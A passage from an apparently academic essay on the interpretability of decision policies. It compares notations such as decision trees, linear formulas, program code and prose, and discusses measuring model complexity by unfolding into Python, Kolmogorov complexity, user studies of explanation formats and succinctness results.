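Kiper and colleagues' results partly support this. Their programmers had complained that the wires in one LabVIEW notation were hard to follow where they crossed. In a revised version, clicking on a box highlighted the wires connected to it. Another nine programmers averaged 92 seconds with this version, or 104 after correcting for their being faster in general, compared with 193 for the original. The notation for the rules had not changed, so the slow times with the original version were a poor guide to how hard the rules were to understand.

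No display can make every policy easy to understand, because some of the difficulty comes from the policy itself. Suppose someone flips a coin to decide whether a car brakes in each of a million situations. There are 2^1,000,000 possible policies of this kind, so most of them need descriptions about a million binary digits long in any notation.

However, the "model beneath" in this objection is undefined. If it is the policy, all five braking forms share it, and so would a neural network that computed the same actions. The network would then be as interpretable as the one-sentence rule, which few people who raise the objection would accept. If it is the code that runs, that code is also written in some notation that a person has to read.

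Presentation can still have an effect when the content is the same. Keller and colleagues' complete tree and risk table both spell out all eight cases, though the table gives a risk for each case, with an instruction to shoot if the risk exceeds 50%. People learned the two about equally fast and made errors at similar rates, which fits the objection, but they remembered the tree better.

Readers may not keep the form they receive. In the debriefing, 17 of the 124 people who had used the complete tree or the table said they had replaced it with their own rule, which was to shoot if there was only one occupant and at least one other sign of a threat. Only one of the 62 users of the sparse tree had done this. Larkin and Simon report that everyone they watched attempt the pulley problem drew a sketch. A poor form therefore hinders readers less if they can quickly turn it into a better one.

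## The view that a common language makes models comparable

User studies can show whether certain readers can answer certain questions with a model, but they are slow and expensive, and nobody could run one for each of several thousand models. Some researchers therefore want to measure models without readers. But each language has its own units. A tree has tests and a network has weights, and there is no obvious way to compare twelve tests with twelve weights. The proposed solution is to translate every model into one plain language and measure it there. This should remove differences in notation and leave only differences between the models themselves.

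Counting in units that belong to one language also makes it easy to leave out parts of a model. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) compares two kinds of policy for the video game Seaquest. In the older kind, NUDGE, 16 rules with 46 conditions choose every action directly, and an average decision takes 23.56 checks. In the newer kind, NEXUS, the rules only choose among skills, which neural networks carry out. Its two versions have two to four rules, three or four conditions and an average of 2.5 or 3 checks per decision. The paper states that these figures leave out the neural skills, but someone who saw only the totals would think NEXUS far simpler, even though single words in its rules stand for whole networks. In a common language, every multiplication inside those networks would count.

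### From a neural network to plain code

Kohler and colleagues have worked this approach out most fully. They point to the cost of studies with people and to the lack of an agreed definition of interpretability, and they propose a procedure that needs no human readers:

1. Take a neural network that already performs a task well.
2. Distil it into simpler models of four kinds: linear policies, decision trees, oblique trees and small neural networks.
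3. *Unfold* each model, which means writing out all its operations as plain sequential Python, without loops or calls to a machine-learning library.
4. Run the program on the task and record its reward, the time it takes to compute one action, and its size in bytes.

Time and size stand in for the two readings of simulatability. Distillation usually changes the policy, while unfolding is an exact rewriting.

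One of their unfolded policies is for MountainCar, a standard simulation in which a car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to the right. The state is the car's position x, from −1.2 to 0.6, and its velocity v, from −0.07 to 0.07. In Gymnasium's documentation, *Mountain Car*, action 0 accelerates the car left, action 1 does nothing and action 2 accelerates it right. Its equations imply that gravity at the steepest point pulls two and a half times as hard as the engine pushes, so the car can't drive straight up and has to rock back and forth to gain speed.

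The policy is linear. It gives each action a score and takes the action with the highest one. With the variables renamed, the program is:

```
left = 0.969*x - 30.830*v + 0.575
coast = -0.205*x + 22.592*v - 0.630
right = -0.763*x + 8.237*v + 0.054
action = 0
best = left
if coast > best:
    action = 1
    best = coast
if right > best:
    action = 2
```

Suppose the car is at −0.5, close to the bottom, and rolling right at 0.01. The scores are

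left: −0.4845 − 0.3083 + 0.575 ≈ −0.22

coast: 0.1025 + 0.2259 − 0.630 ≈ −0.30

right: 0.3815 + 0.0824 + 0.054 ≈ 0.52

The third is the highest, so the program chooses action 2 and the car accelerates to the right. The calculation takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons, which anyone with a calculator can do in a minute or two.

It is harder to see what the policy does in general. Subtracting the first score from the third shows that "right" beats "left" when

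v > 0.044x + 0.013

At position −0.5, this holds unless the car is rolling left faster than about 0.009. The policy therefore mostly pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, as you would push a swing, and coasts only when the car is moving right at some speed. This strategy is sensible and can be described in a short sentence, but no line of the program expresses it.

### What 40,000 policies showed

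Kohler and colleagues applied the procedure to roughly 40,000 policies for control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. They first checked whether unfolding was necessary by measuring the models as they came out of the software library. Models of the same class scored almost alike, whatever their size, probably because a library call has a fixed overhead and processes all of a network's weights in bulk, so a few more weights make little difference. Differences between small and large models of the same class appeared only after unfolding. This supports the method, since any useful measure of simplicity should separate a small tree from a large one.

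Across model classes, trees were faster but networks could be smaller, so even in a common language, which class is simpler depends on whether we judge simulatability by speed or size.

No single class was best for every task either, once Kohler and colleagues also considered reward. A small neural network gave the best trade-off on LunarLander, in which the player lands a spacecraft, and a tree gave the best one on Pong. Some simpler policies even earned more reward than more complex ones. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) report that a tree they distilled from a LunarLander network averaged a reward of 233, while the network averaged 149. The difference shows that distillation changed the policy. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had overfitted, meaning that it had adapted too closely to its training experience.

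These results count against the simplest version of the class-based view, that trees are always the more interpretable choice. On LunarLander, a designer who picked a tree without measuring would have missed a better option, at least by Kohler and colleagues' measure.

They also compared their measures with something other than running time and bytes, namely how long a solver takes to verify a policy. A solver answers queries such as whether any state within certain limits could lead to a certain output. Networks that scored as simpler also took less time to verify. (What complexity theory can prove about such questions is the subject of a later section.)

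This check covered only ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, so it can't show that the measures rank a tree correctly against a network, which is the comparison that a common language is supposed to make possible. The queries were random, whereas an engineer would ask about particular dangers. Kohler and colleagues also reported times only for queries where the solver proved that no such state existed. The result is still useful to people who want to verify networks, but solver time is no better than processor time as a measure of how hard a model is for a person to read.

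### One policy still has many programs

A common language does not give each policy a single size. Three of the forms of the braking policy can be written directly as Python expressions:

| Original form | Python expression | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | `C + F + W >= 2` | 14 |
| Decision tree | `(F or W) if C else (F and W)` | 28 |
| DNF | `(C and F) or (C and W) or (F and W)` | 35 |

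All three expressions compute the same policy in the same language, but the longest is two and a half times as long as the shortest. Translating the models into Python puts them all on one scale, but each keeps the structure it had in its original language, as a tree does, so part of that language's effect remains.

The same thing happens within a single class. Ringer and Tokic shorten trees in several ways, one of which is to replace a test with an action when both branches lead to that action. Such tests are common because the distillation method doesn't penalise them. Ringer and Tokic measure size by the number of leaves because it doesn't depend on syntax. But removing these tests reduces the number of leaves without changing the policy, so even a leaf count describes a particular tree and not the policy.

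An obvious fix is to use the shortest program that computes the policy instead of the one distillation produced. The length of that shortest program is the policy's Kolmogorov complexity, a quantity with a long history.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A policy for finitely many situations can be written as such a string. The braking policy is 00010111 if the eight situations are listed in the order 000, 001, 010 and so on, with the digits standing for C, F and W, and a 1 in the policy string means "brake".

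The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. The *invariance theorem* limits how much. If A and B are universal languages, which means that each can express any computation, there is a constant c such that for every string s

|K_A(s) − K_B(s)| ≤ c

where K_A(s) and K_B(s) are the lengths of the shortest programs for s in the two languages. The constant depends on the languages but not on the string.

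The proof uses an interpreter for language B written in language A. Attaching the shortest program for s in B to this interpreter gives a program in A that outputs s and is longer than the original only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov, Chaitin and Solomonoff found the result independently in the 1960s.

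This result seems to support the common-language view, because it makes the choice of Python nearly harmless for long strings. Kolmogorov argued that the complexity of a text like *War and Peace* is for practical purposes unique, since an interpreter is tiny compared with the novel. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) makes the same point about LISP and Python, noting that the constant may be large but stops mattering once the strings are long enough.

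But models that people can read are short, so the constant can determine how they rank. Suppose a second braking policy brakes when the car ahead is close or when both of the other signs are present. The table gives the shortest version of this policy and of the first one in two notations, where length counts letters, numbers and operators but not brackets.

| Policy | Sums compared with a threshold | "And" and "or" |
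|---|---|---|
| At least two of the three signs | C + F + W ≥ 2 (7 symbols) | (C and (F or W)) or (F and W) (9 symbols) |
| Close, or both of the others | 2C + F + W ≥ 2 (8 symbols) | C or (F and W) (5 symbols) |

The first policy is simpler when written with sums, and the second is simpler when written with "and" and "or". Each notation could be the built-in shorthand of a universal language, though neither is one itself. Suppose that two such languages exist and that an interpreter for either one, written in the other, takes 100 symbols. By the theorem, the length of a policy can then change by up to 100 symbols between the languages. Here one policy's length changes by two symbols and the other's by three, which reverses the ranking while staying well within the theorem's limit.

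The theorem does protect a ranking when the gap is large enough. If policy q needs more than 2c symbols more than policy p in language A, then

K_B(q) ≥ K_A(q) − c > K_A(p) + c ≥ K_B(p)

so q is also the longer one in B. With an interpreter of 100 symbols, the gap has to exceed 200. The whole MountainCar program has only about 200 characters.

Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, explain that for any two strings, someone can construct a universal language that reverses their order of complexity. For example, a complicated string can be built into the language so that a very short program produces it. The string's complexity is then in the interpreter, which isn't counted. The one-word neural skills in NEXUS have much the same effect on its rule counts. Delahaye and Zenil would like to rule out such languages and keep only "natural"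 ones, so they look for groups of simple machines that rank strings similarly by complexity. In one of their experiments, two quite different kinds of machine produced similar but not identical rankings of the eight strings of length three. This is encouraging for very short strings, but it doesn't show that a natural language for driving policies exists. Python was designed for writing general software, so it is hardly neutral between sums and "if" statements.

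The theorem also concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, which no algorithm can compute in general. Kohler and colleagues measure the programs they have, which may be far from the shortest. The theorem covers only length, and a very short program can take an enormous time to run, so it gives no guarantee about rankings by time per decision.

### What unfolding takes away

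The second objection concerns unfolding. Suppose a policy brakes when at least ten of nineteen warning signs are present, and the signs are stored in a list called `s`. A programmer would write `sum(s) >= 10`, which has 12 characters. Unfolded, the same test begins `s[0] + s[1] + s[2]`, continues to `s[18]`, and has 145 characters. Most programmers would understand the short version at once, but with the long one they would have to check that no sign is missing or repeated.

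Loops and named functions let a reader understand a pattern once and then stop thinking about its parts. Unfolding removes them, which makes some models look harder to understand than they are, especially models with a lot of repetition. A neural network is highly repetitive, since each unit does the same kind of calculation with different weights, but a reader who knows the pattern still has to make sense of the weights.

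Kohler and colleagues still have a good reason to unfold, since otherwise authors could hide any amount of computation behind a name. But `sum` and the name of a neural skill are each a single word that stands for many operations, and only `sum` helps readers, because they already know what it does and can predict its result. Counting symbols doesn't capture this difference, which depends on what the reader knows. A common language therefore has to expand both, which removes a helpful abbreviation, or neither, which leaves the neural skill's computation hidden.

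The measurements also don't depend on what the inputs mean. If someone replaced `x` and `v` in the MountainCar program with two quantities unfamiliar to drivers, its running time and length would stay the same. In discussing their own measure, Ringer and Tokic similarly concede that people may find a larger tree more readable than a smaller one if the larger one's attributes are easier to understand.

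### Processor time and human effort

Using running time assumes that operations which take time for a computer also take effort for a person. Slack and colleagues tested something close to this. They rewrote the prediction code of their trees, logistic regressions and small networks in pure Python and counted the operations that each model performed on each input. Before collecting data, they registered the predictions that people would take longer and make more mistakes when there were more operations.

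The first prediction held, as people took longer when the number of operations rose, most clearly when they worked out a model's output for the original input. Slack and colleagues call this unsurprising, because their worksheets for the linear models and networks led people through the arithmetic step by step. The second prediction, that accuracy would fall as the number of operations rose, held clearly only for trees. The linear models and networks showed no clear trend.

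The data also can't separate the effect of a higher operation count from the effect of a different kind of model, because the operation counts of the linear models and the networks did not overlap. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations. But they never saw a tree or a linear model that needed as many, so it is unclear whether they failed because of the number of operations or because the model was a network. The evidence that operation counts predict mistakes is therefore good within one class, where a common language is least needed, but weak between classes.

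The operation count also depends on how the code is written. In Slack and colleagues' version, each test in a tree takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the current node is a leaf, and making the comparison. Reaching the leaf adds two more, so a path with five tests takes 3 × 5 + 2 = 17 operations. If the tree is instead written out as nested "if" statements, the program doesn't have to check for leaves, because its position in the code determines whether it has reached one. The same path then takes ten operations, although someone following the tree on paper does the same work in both cases. The count for a linear formula that was already written out stays the same.

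Even with an agreed count of operations, their relative difficulty differs between a computer and a person. Python takes roughly as long to multiply two numbers as to compare them. A person can see at a glance that 0.01 is greater than −0.02 but will probably want a calculator, or at least a moment, to work out 30.830 × 0.01. A computer might take about the same time to run the MountainCar program, with its 14 operations, as to follow a tree path with 14 tests, but most people would surely finish the tree first.

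Kohler and colleagues point out that their measurements lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies, in which trees have tended to do better than networks. This is weak support for using time as a stand-in for interpretability. Almost any measure that penalises arithmetic would rank small trees ahead of networks, so the agreement doesn't show that time is better than rival measures. The user studies also can't support both time and size as measures, since networks sometimes do better than trees on size.

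### The case for a fixed convention

Defenders of a common language can accept nearly all of this and reply that a convention can be useful without being uniquely correct. Information theorists already work this way. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) fixes one universal language, LISP, "for concreteness", and defines complexity relative to it. If everyone unfolds models into Python under the same rules, two laboratories that measure the same program will get the same size, and on the same machine they should get similar running times, so a third laboratory can check both measurements.

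Expressing models in a common language lets researchers make claims that can be wrong by a definite amount, such as that a policy's unfolded program has 4,000 bytes. Researchers often call a policy interpretable because it is a tree, which gives readers no way to measure how wrong the claim is. The convention also prevents the worst abuses, such as leaving out a neural network, because authors have to unfold everything.

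The benefit lasts only as long as researchers keep to the convention, and they have already begun to depart from it. Ringer and Tokic model their benchmark on that of Kohler and colleagues, but they drop neural networks because they consider trees easier for people to understand, and they report size in leaves. A network has no leaves, so their sizes can't be compared with those of the networks that Kohler and colleagues measured. They also write that user studies are still needed to establish which measures match human understanding.

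Laboratories that use the same language can get the same measurement and all be wrong in the same way. Repeating the measurement in a second language with different built-in operations would at least show how much the result depends on the choice of language. If one policy needs 300 bytes in Python and another needs 300,000, the first will probably still be shorter in any other reasonable language. If they need 300 and 320, different built-in operations could easily reverse the order, so the first policy would seem simpler mostly because of the choice of Python.

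## Experiments that give people the same decision rules in different forms

A decision tree and a paragraph that spells out all its branches can unfold into the same Python program, so they have the same size and running time when measured in Python. If people still understand one better, the difference must come from how the policy is presented. Most of the user studies described so far can't isolate the effect of presentation, because their models differed in policy as well as notation. A few researchers have kept the content fixed, or nearly so, and changed how people saw it.

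### One highway policy in four displays

The most direct experiment with a driving policy is the highway study by Tambwekar and colleagues from the first section. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) is the journal version. The study used one of 200 policies that online workers had built as decision trees. The tree has seven tests and eight leaves, and every decision takes three tests. Each participant saw the policy as a drawing of the tree, a paragraph of basic text, a simplified text with plainer wording and indentation, or a program made of if-else statements.

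Each of the 231 participants, recruited online, saw one of four displays and one of two introductory videos. The same policy drove the car in both videos, but the car reached a finish line in one and crashed in the other. The eight groups averaged about 29 people, or about 58 per display. The results for different displays therefore come from different people.

Each clip lasted eight seconds, and participants chose the car's next actions from five options, such as "move right and speed up". They saw the same four clips before and after they received the explanation, then filled in a survey. Practice may have improved their second attempts, but it should have helped every group about equally.

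The main score is the confidence-weighted one described in the first section. With four clips before the explanation and four after it, the score can range from −8 to 8. Suppose someone first gets two clips right and two wrong, all with a confidence of 0.6. The right and wrong answers cancel out, so the first total is 0. With the explanation, the same person gets three right at 0.8 and one wrong at 0.4, for a total of 2.4 − 0.4 = 2. The score is the second total minus the first, or 2 − 0 = 2.

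The score can also rise when predictions don't improve. Someone who gets every clip wrong both times, but goes from extremely confident (1) to not confident (0.2), moves from −4 to −0.8 and scores 3.2. Learning that one doesn't understand a car is useful, but it is different from being able to predict what the car will do. The number of correct answers is a better measure of simulatability.

The table shows the differences on these two measures that Tambwekar and Gombolay report as significant, with standard errors in brackets. The estimates are the same in the 2022 and journal versions.

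| Comparison | Extra correct answers, out of 4 | Extra points on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tree over simplified text | 1.26 (0.37) | 2.52 (0.56) |
| Tree over basic text | 1.14 (0.35) | – |
| Program over simplified text | – | 1.41 (0.56) |

A lead of more than one correct answer out of four is large, given that guessing would produce 0.8 correct answers on average. The program has the same branching structure as the tree, and the article reports no significant difference between them. The data are therefore stronger evidence for a difference between prose and forms that lay out the branches than for a special advantage of tree drawings.

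All the questions about the clips were forward questions, which should suit nested forms according to the match-mismatch hypothesis. Nobody asked participants in which situations the car would change lanes, so the experiment can't show whether the tree would also have done better on backward questions.

### Ratings that favoured the simplified text

The survey had five scales: usefulness, ease of use, attitude, trust and intention to use. On usefulness, people who had the simplified text gave higher ratings than those who had the program (estimate 47.6, standard error 12.5) or the tree (29.1, standard error 12.5). Tambwekar and Gombolay transformed the ratings before analysing them, so these estimates are not points on the rating scale, and their ratios to the standard errors are more informative. The text led the tree by 2.3 standard errors on usefulness, while the tree led the text by 3.4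 on correct answers.

Tambwekar and Gombolay call this a "preference-performance tradeoff". The phrase suggests a wider split than the results show. Between tree and text, the split appears on only one of the five scales, usefulness. People rated the tree and both texts easier to use than the program, with no reported difference between the tree and the texts. On intention to use, the simplified text beat only the program, and no display stood out on trust. The paper's discussion gives p < 0.001 for the greater usefulness of language, but that figure is for the comparison with the program, and the figure for the tree is p < 0.05.

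"Preference" is also an imprecise word for these results, since no participant compared two displays. The survey items refer to "this explainable agent", so people may have been rating the car as much as its explanation. Those who watched the car succeed reported a better attitude than those who watched it crash, even though which video they watched made no difference to how well they predicted.

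Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023) did let people compare forms in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*. Their 17 participants directed a car through a city with an assistant that was sometimes wrong, much as in the later experiment by Silva and colleagues. Each person got explanations as sentences, as a decision tree with the relevant nodes highlighted, and as a heatmap over the street scene. People ranked sentences first, heatmaps second and trees last. They accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with heatmaps, but the paper reports no significant difference between sentences and trees on this measure.

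The task partly explains why sentences did well. Whenever the advice was wrong, the explanation mentioned something irrelevant, as in "We should turn left because it's near noon." Participants could spot bad advice by noticing the irrelevant reason, without working out what a policy would do in a new situation. Still, five of the 17 did best with a form other than sentences, and some performed worst with the form they liked most.

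### Whether the texts contained the whole tree

The highway study isolates the effect of form only if the texts held the same information as the tree, and its published versions differ on where the basic text came from. In 2022, Tambwekar and colleagues wrote that it came from their dataset, in which online workers described the trees they had built in their own words. Descriptions of highway policies averaged 92 words. The researchers kept only descriptions that matched the tree under a fixed rubric, and made minor corrections. But in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023), Tambwekar and Gombolay write that a template produced the text from the tree, and the journal version gives the same account.

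This matters because a person can omit a branch or write an ambiguous sentence, while a template that goes through every branch can't omit any. There is some indirect evidence that most of the workers' descriptions contained enough to rebuild the tree. Tambwekar and colleagues trained a neural network to turn such descriptions back into trees, and for highway policies it reproduced the whole tree exactly 81% of the time. The other 19% could reflect gaps in the descriptions or mistakes by the network.

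Any details lost in simplifying the text can't explain most of the gap between its readers and readers of the tree, because readers of the basic text trailed the tree's readers by nearly as much. One participant also complained that the simplified text had separate statements for left and right where one would have been enough, which suggests that it still listed the branches one by one.

The journal version describes all four displays as "perfectly sound and complete". That is plausible, but a direct test would be more convincing. Experimenters could give new readers each highway text to keep in view and check whether they draw the same tree.

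### Readers with and without computing experience

Tambwekar and colleagues expected experience with computers to affect which form helps. In 2022 they reported that people with little computer-science experience had "significantly better prediction scores" with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. In the journal version, they changed this to "significantly improved relative prediction scores". The figures are the same in both versions (2.16 points against the tree and 1.44 against the program), and they support only the journal version's weaker claim.

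The figures are interaction estimates, which means that they measure how much the gap between two forms changes with experience. They do not measure the gap itself. Suppose the tree's lead of 2.52 points applies to experienced readers, and inexperienced readers lose 2.16 points of it. The tree is then still ahead among inexperienced readers:

2.52 − 2.16 = 0.36 points

The tree's lead over the simplified text in number of correct answers similarly shrinks from 1.26 to 0.25 (1.26 − 1.01, using an interaction estimate from the 2022 appendix).

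This calculation depends on how the researchers coded experience. If 2.52 is instead the average lead over all participants, the tree does better. Only 46 of the 231 participants, about a fifth, reported any computer-science experience. If L is the tree's lead among the others, and experience adds 2.16 points to it, then

L + 0.2 × 2.16 = 2.52, so L ≈ 2.1 points

On either reading, inexperienced people did not predict better from the text than from the tree. The tree helped them less than it helped experienced people, and perhaps hardly at all.

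On the first reading, most of the tree's advantage comes from the 46 experienced participants, about a dozen per display. On the second, the advantage holds for nearly everyone. Participants also rated their own experience, on a scale from "very inexperienced" to "very experienced", and may have judged themselves by different standards.

Both texts also had less of an advantage over the program in usefulness ratings among people with more experience. This fits participants' comments, in which people with little programming background often found the program confusing and one called it "functionally useless" for the task. Whether people described themselves as visual or verbal learners made no detectable difference to their ratings or predictions.

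### Decision tables against trees and rules

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues added a form that the highway study lacked. A decision table sets out combinations of conditions side by side, with the action for each. The braking policy from the first section looks like this:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Case 6 |
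|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead close? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Gap closing fast? | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Road wet? | either | yes | no | yes | no | either |
| Action | brake | brake | carry on | brake | carry on | carry on |

The six cases are the six leaves of the braking tree. A reader follows the tree's lines downwards but looks for the matching column in the table. To work out when the car brakes, the reader can scan the table's bottom row and then read upwards.

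Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables with binary trees, propositional rules (if-then rules whose conditions each test a single input) and oblique rules (which test weighted sums of inputs). Inexperienced users solved problems with these forms, and their accuracy, speed and confidence were all significantly higher with tables. In a vote afterwards, they also clearly preferred tables for ease of use.

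How much of the table's lead comes from its form depends on whether the forms contained the same rules. Tables, binary trees and propositional rules can express one another exactly, because all of them test inputs one at a time. Oblique rules usually have no exact equivalent in these forms, as the example of the ball and the paddle showed. The table may therefore lead oblique rules partly because the policies differed and partly because weighted sums require arithmetic. Its lead over trees is more interesting, because people often name trees as the model example of an interpretable form.

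People in this experiment preferred the form they performed best with, so preference and performance don't always conflict. But tables aren't best for every task. Keller and colleagues' participants remembered a complete tree better than a table, whereas Huysmans and colleagues' users were solving problems. A layout that is good for looking things up may be poor for memorising.

### Logical proofs as trees and as text

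Proofs raise the same question about form as policies do. *In the Head of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies with proofs in description logic, a formal language for statements about categories. Such a proof explains, for instance, why a medical database implies that amputating a finger is also amputating a hand. It can be shown as a tree, which connects each conclusion to the statements it follows from, or as text, which gives the steps one after another with words like "since" and repeats a statement when a later step needs it.

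In the first study, researchers interviewed 16 students who knew some logic. Each student worked through four proofs, one for each combination of length (long or short) and form (tree or text). They rated short proofs as easier in both forms, and their experience with logic made no detectable difference. Some noticed a strange medical assumption without reading the proof. In later studies the researchers therefore used invented words, as in "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes", or plain letters.

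In the second study, with 101 people, scores on a short test of general reasoning ability explained 30% of the variation in how well people did on logic tasks. This study did not compare forms.

The third study used that test with 173 people. Every participant saw proofs as trees and as text, with and without interactive features. Both forms used the same kind of English statements, so they differed mainly in layout. People answered questions such as which statement could replace a certain step. They tended to rank trees as more comprehensible than text, although the effects were tiny and came mainly from people who did well on the ability test. People answered no more accurately with one form than with the other, whether they had scored high or low on the test.

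That result is weak evidence that form makes no difference. The average score was 2.36 out of 12, and even people with high ability scores averaged only 2.87. When hardly anyone can answer the questions, an experiment is unlikely to detect the benefit of a better display. Alrabbaa and colleagues also suspect that some online participants were rushing to get paid.

The researchers made the proofs easier for the fourth study, in which 108 people each saw only trees or only text. The ability test no longer predicted performance, so they did not test whether the best form depended on ability. The series had nearly 400 participants, but the only reported test of whether form affected objective performance used the 173 people in the third study.

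### What clinicians liked in a risk model

In *CHiRPE* (2026), Fong, Wang and colleagues describe a system that predicts from transcripts of clinical interviews whether a person is at high risk of psychosis. They explain its predictions with SHAP, which scores each word by how far it pushed the prediction up or down. Twenty-eight clinical experts, including psychiatrists and psychologists, rated how interpretable they found seven ways of presenting this information.

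| Format | Mean rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with words coloured by influence | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| Most influential sentence | 4.25 |
| One short narrative | 4.08 |
| Bar chart of symptoms with one narrative | 4.32 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |

For these clinicians, the choice of unit mattered more than the choice between picture and text, as Doshi-Velez and Kim's idea of cognitive chunks would suggest. The largest gain between similar formats, 1.53 points, came from replacing a bar chart of words with a bar chart of symptoms. Both charts show SHAP values, but the second averages them within symptom areas such as ideas of guilt. Changing from the symptom chart to any of the text formats added at most 0.54 points.

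The formats also differ in content. A language model writes each narrative from the influential passage and the sentences around it, and adds a quotation from the interview. Clinicians who read the narrative therefore learn things about the patient that the bar charts leave out. The high ratings may reflect this better account of the patient rather than a clearer view of the classifier. Fong and colleagues also consulted clinicians when designing the better-rated formats, which is good practice for a product but gives those formats an advantage in a comparison.

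Nobody asked the 28 experts to predict what the classifier would do with another interview, or to spot a case it got wrong. Given the highway study, it would be risky to assume that they would do best at either task with the format they rated highest. A fluent narrative about a patient's guilt could be just as convincing when the classifier was wrong.

### Where this leaves the three views

The highway experiment shows a limit of measuring models in a common language. The same Python program could represent all four displays, but readers of the tree scored more than 25 percentage points higher than readers of the texts. Kohler and colleagues could fairly reply that their method measures models and that displays are a separate problem. But then, even with a perfect measurement, a designer can't judge from a policy's size in bytes how well people will predict it without also choosing a display.

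The tree helped the people who saw it, but those who read the texts had the same tree in words and did not benefit, so being a tree is not enough to make a policy interpretable. The results fit better with the weaker view that some displays are clearer than others for most people, with tables first, then trees and nested code, and prose last. No performance result in these experiments contradicts that order, since the proofs produced no measurable difference and sentences beat only heatmaps in the city experiment.

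The relational view also implies that the best form changes with the reader or the question, but these experiments provide little evidence of such reversals in performance. Computing experience changed the size of the tree's lead on the highway but probably didn't reverse it. Alrabbaa and colleagues found no effect of ability, but their test was too hard to reveal one. None of the experiments varied the direction of the question, so the best support on that point still comes from the older work on programming notations.

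The relational view fits the ratings much better, because no single order of forms accounts for all of them. People rated simplified text as more useful than a tree for a highway policy, but ranked trees slightly above text for proofs. Users in the 2011 experiment preferred tables, and clinicians gave their highest rating to a chart combined with a narrative. However, ratings can't show which form helps people predict. The highway study ended up with 46 experienced participants because it took whoever signed up. Testing whether programmers and beginners need different forms to perform well would require deliberately recruiting enough of both.

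## How translation changes the size of a model and what can be computed from it

The highway policy had only seven tests, so its tree, its program and its texts were all short enough to read. Translating a larger policy exactly into another language can make it thousands of times longer, and can change which questions a computer can answer about it in a reasonable time. Researchers can prove results about both effects without testing human readers.

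### At least five of nine signs

Suppose the car now has nine warning signs and brakes when at least five are present. The linear formula hardly changes. It adds up nine inputs, each with a weight of 1, and compares the total with 5.

A *decision diagram* is a decision tree whose branches can rejoin. The braking tree for three signs contains the test "Road wet?" twice, with the same consequences each time, so a diagram can merge the two and needs four tests instead of five. With nine signs, someone who checks them in order only has to remember how many have been present so far and how many absent. The car brakes once five are present and carries on once five are absent. Until then, both counts are between 0 and 4, so the diagram is a 5 × 5 grid with one test for each of the 25 combinations. *BDD4BNN* (2021), which describes a method for analysing neural networks, builds diagrams for "at least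 k of n" rules on the same kind of grid, with k rows and n − k + 1 columns.

A DNF has to cover every situation in which exactly five signs are present. The condition that covers such a situation must include all five signs, because if it left one out, it would hold with only four signs present and the car would brake when it shouldn't. Each set of five signs therefore needs its own condition, and there are 9!/(5! × 4!) = 126 such sets.

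By the same argument, a tree needs a separate "brake" leaf for each of the 126 situations with exactly five signs present, and a separate "carry on" leaf for each of the 126 with exactly five absent. A tree that checks the signs in order and stops at the fifth present or fifth absent one has exactly these 252 leaves.

| Form | Two of three signs | Five of nine | Ten of nineteen |
|---|---|---|---|
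| Linear formula (weights) | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| Decision diagram (tests) | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| DNF (conditions) | 3 | 126 | 92,378 |
| Decision tree (leaves) | 6 | 252 | 184,756 |

Computing one output with the nine-sign tree is still easy, since no path has more than nine tests, but the whole tree is too large to read comfortably.

An ensemble does much better here than a single tree. Akutsu, Melkman and Takasu (2023) point out in *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees* that a majority rule is trivial for trees that vote. Nine trees with one question each are enough, although people usually consider such ensembles black boxes.

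### A policy that suits the tree

Linear formulas are not always more compact than trees. For example, a car's response might depend on its speed on a motorway and on its distance from the car ahead elsewhere. Let M be 1 on a motorway, S be 1 when the car is going too fast, and D be 1 when the car ahead is too close. A tree needs three tests, starting with M, followed by S if M is 1 or D if M is 0.

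No single linear threshold can express this policy. Suppose there were weights a, b and c and a threshold t such that the car brakes when aM + bS + cD ≥ t. Four of the eight situations then require the following:

| Situation | Action | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, too fast, not too close | Brake | a + b ≥ t |
| Elsewhere, not too fast, too close | Brake | c ≥ t |
| Motorway, not too fast, too close | Carry on | a + c < t |
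| Elsewhere, too fast, not too close | Carry on | b < t |

Adding the two "brake" rows gives a + b + c ≥ 2t, and adding the two "carry on" rows gives a + b + c < 2t. Both can't be true, so no such weights exist.

Two linear conditions joined by "and" are enough, namely M + D ≥ 1 and S ≥ M. But linear models aren't always the best choice, even when several conditions are allowed. In *Pseudo-Boolean Constraints from a Knowledge Representation Perspective*, Le Berre, Marquis and colleagues (2018) consider a rule that holds when an odd number of inputs are 1. A diagram only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even, so it needs 17 tests for nine inputs. Their proof implies that each linear condition joined by "and" can rule out only one of the 256 input combinations with an even count, so the rule needs 256 conditions. Conversely, *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints*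 (2014) describes single linear conditions with unequal weights whose diagrams grow exponentially, no matter what fixed order the inputs are tested in.

### Succinctness

Darwiche and Marquis (2002), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, give a general way to compare languages by size. A language L₁ is *at least as succinct as* a language L₂ if there is a polynomial p such that every model α in L₂ has an equivalent model β in L₁ with

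|β| ≤ p(|α|)

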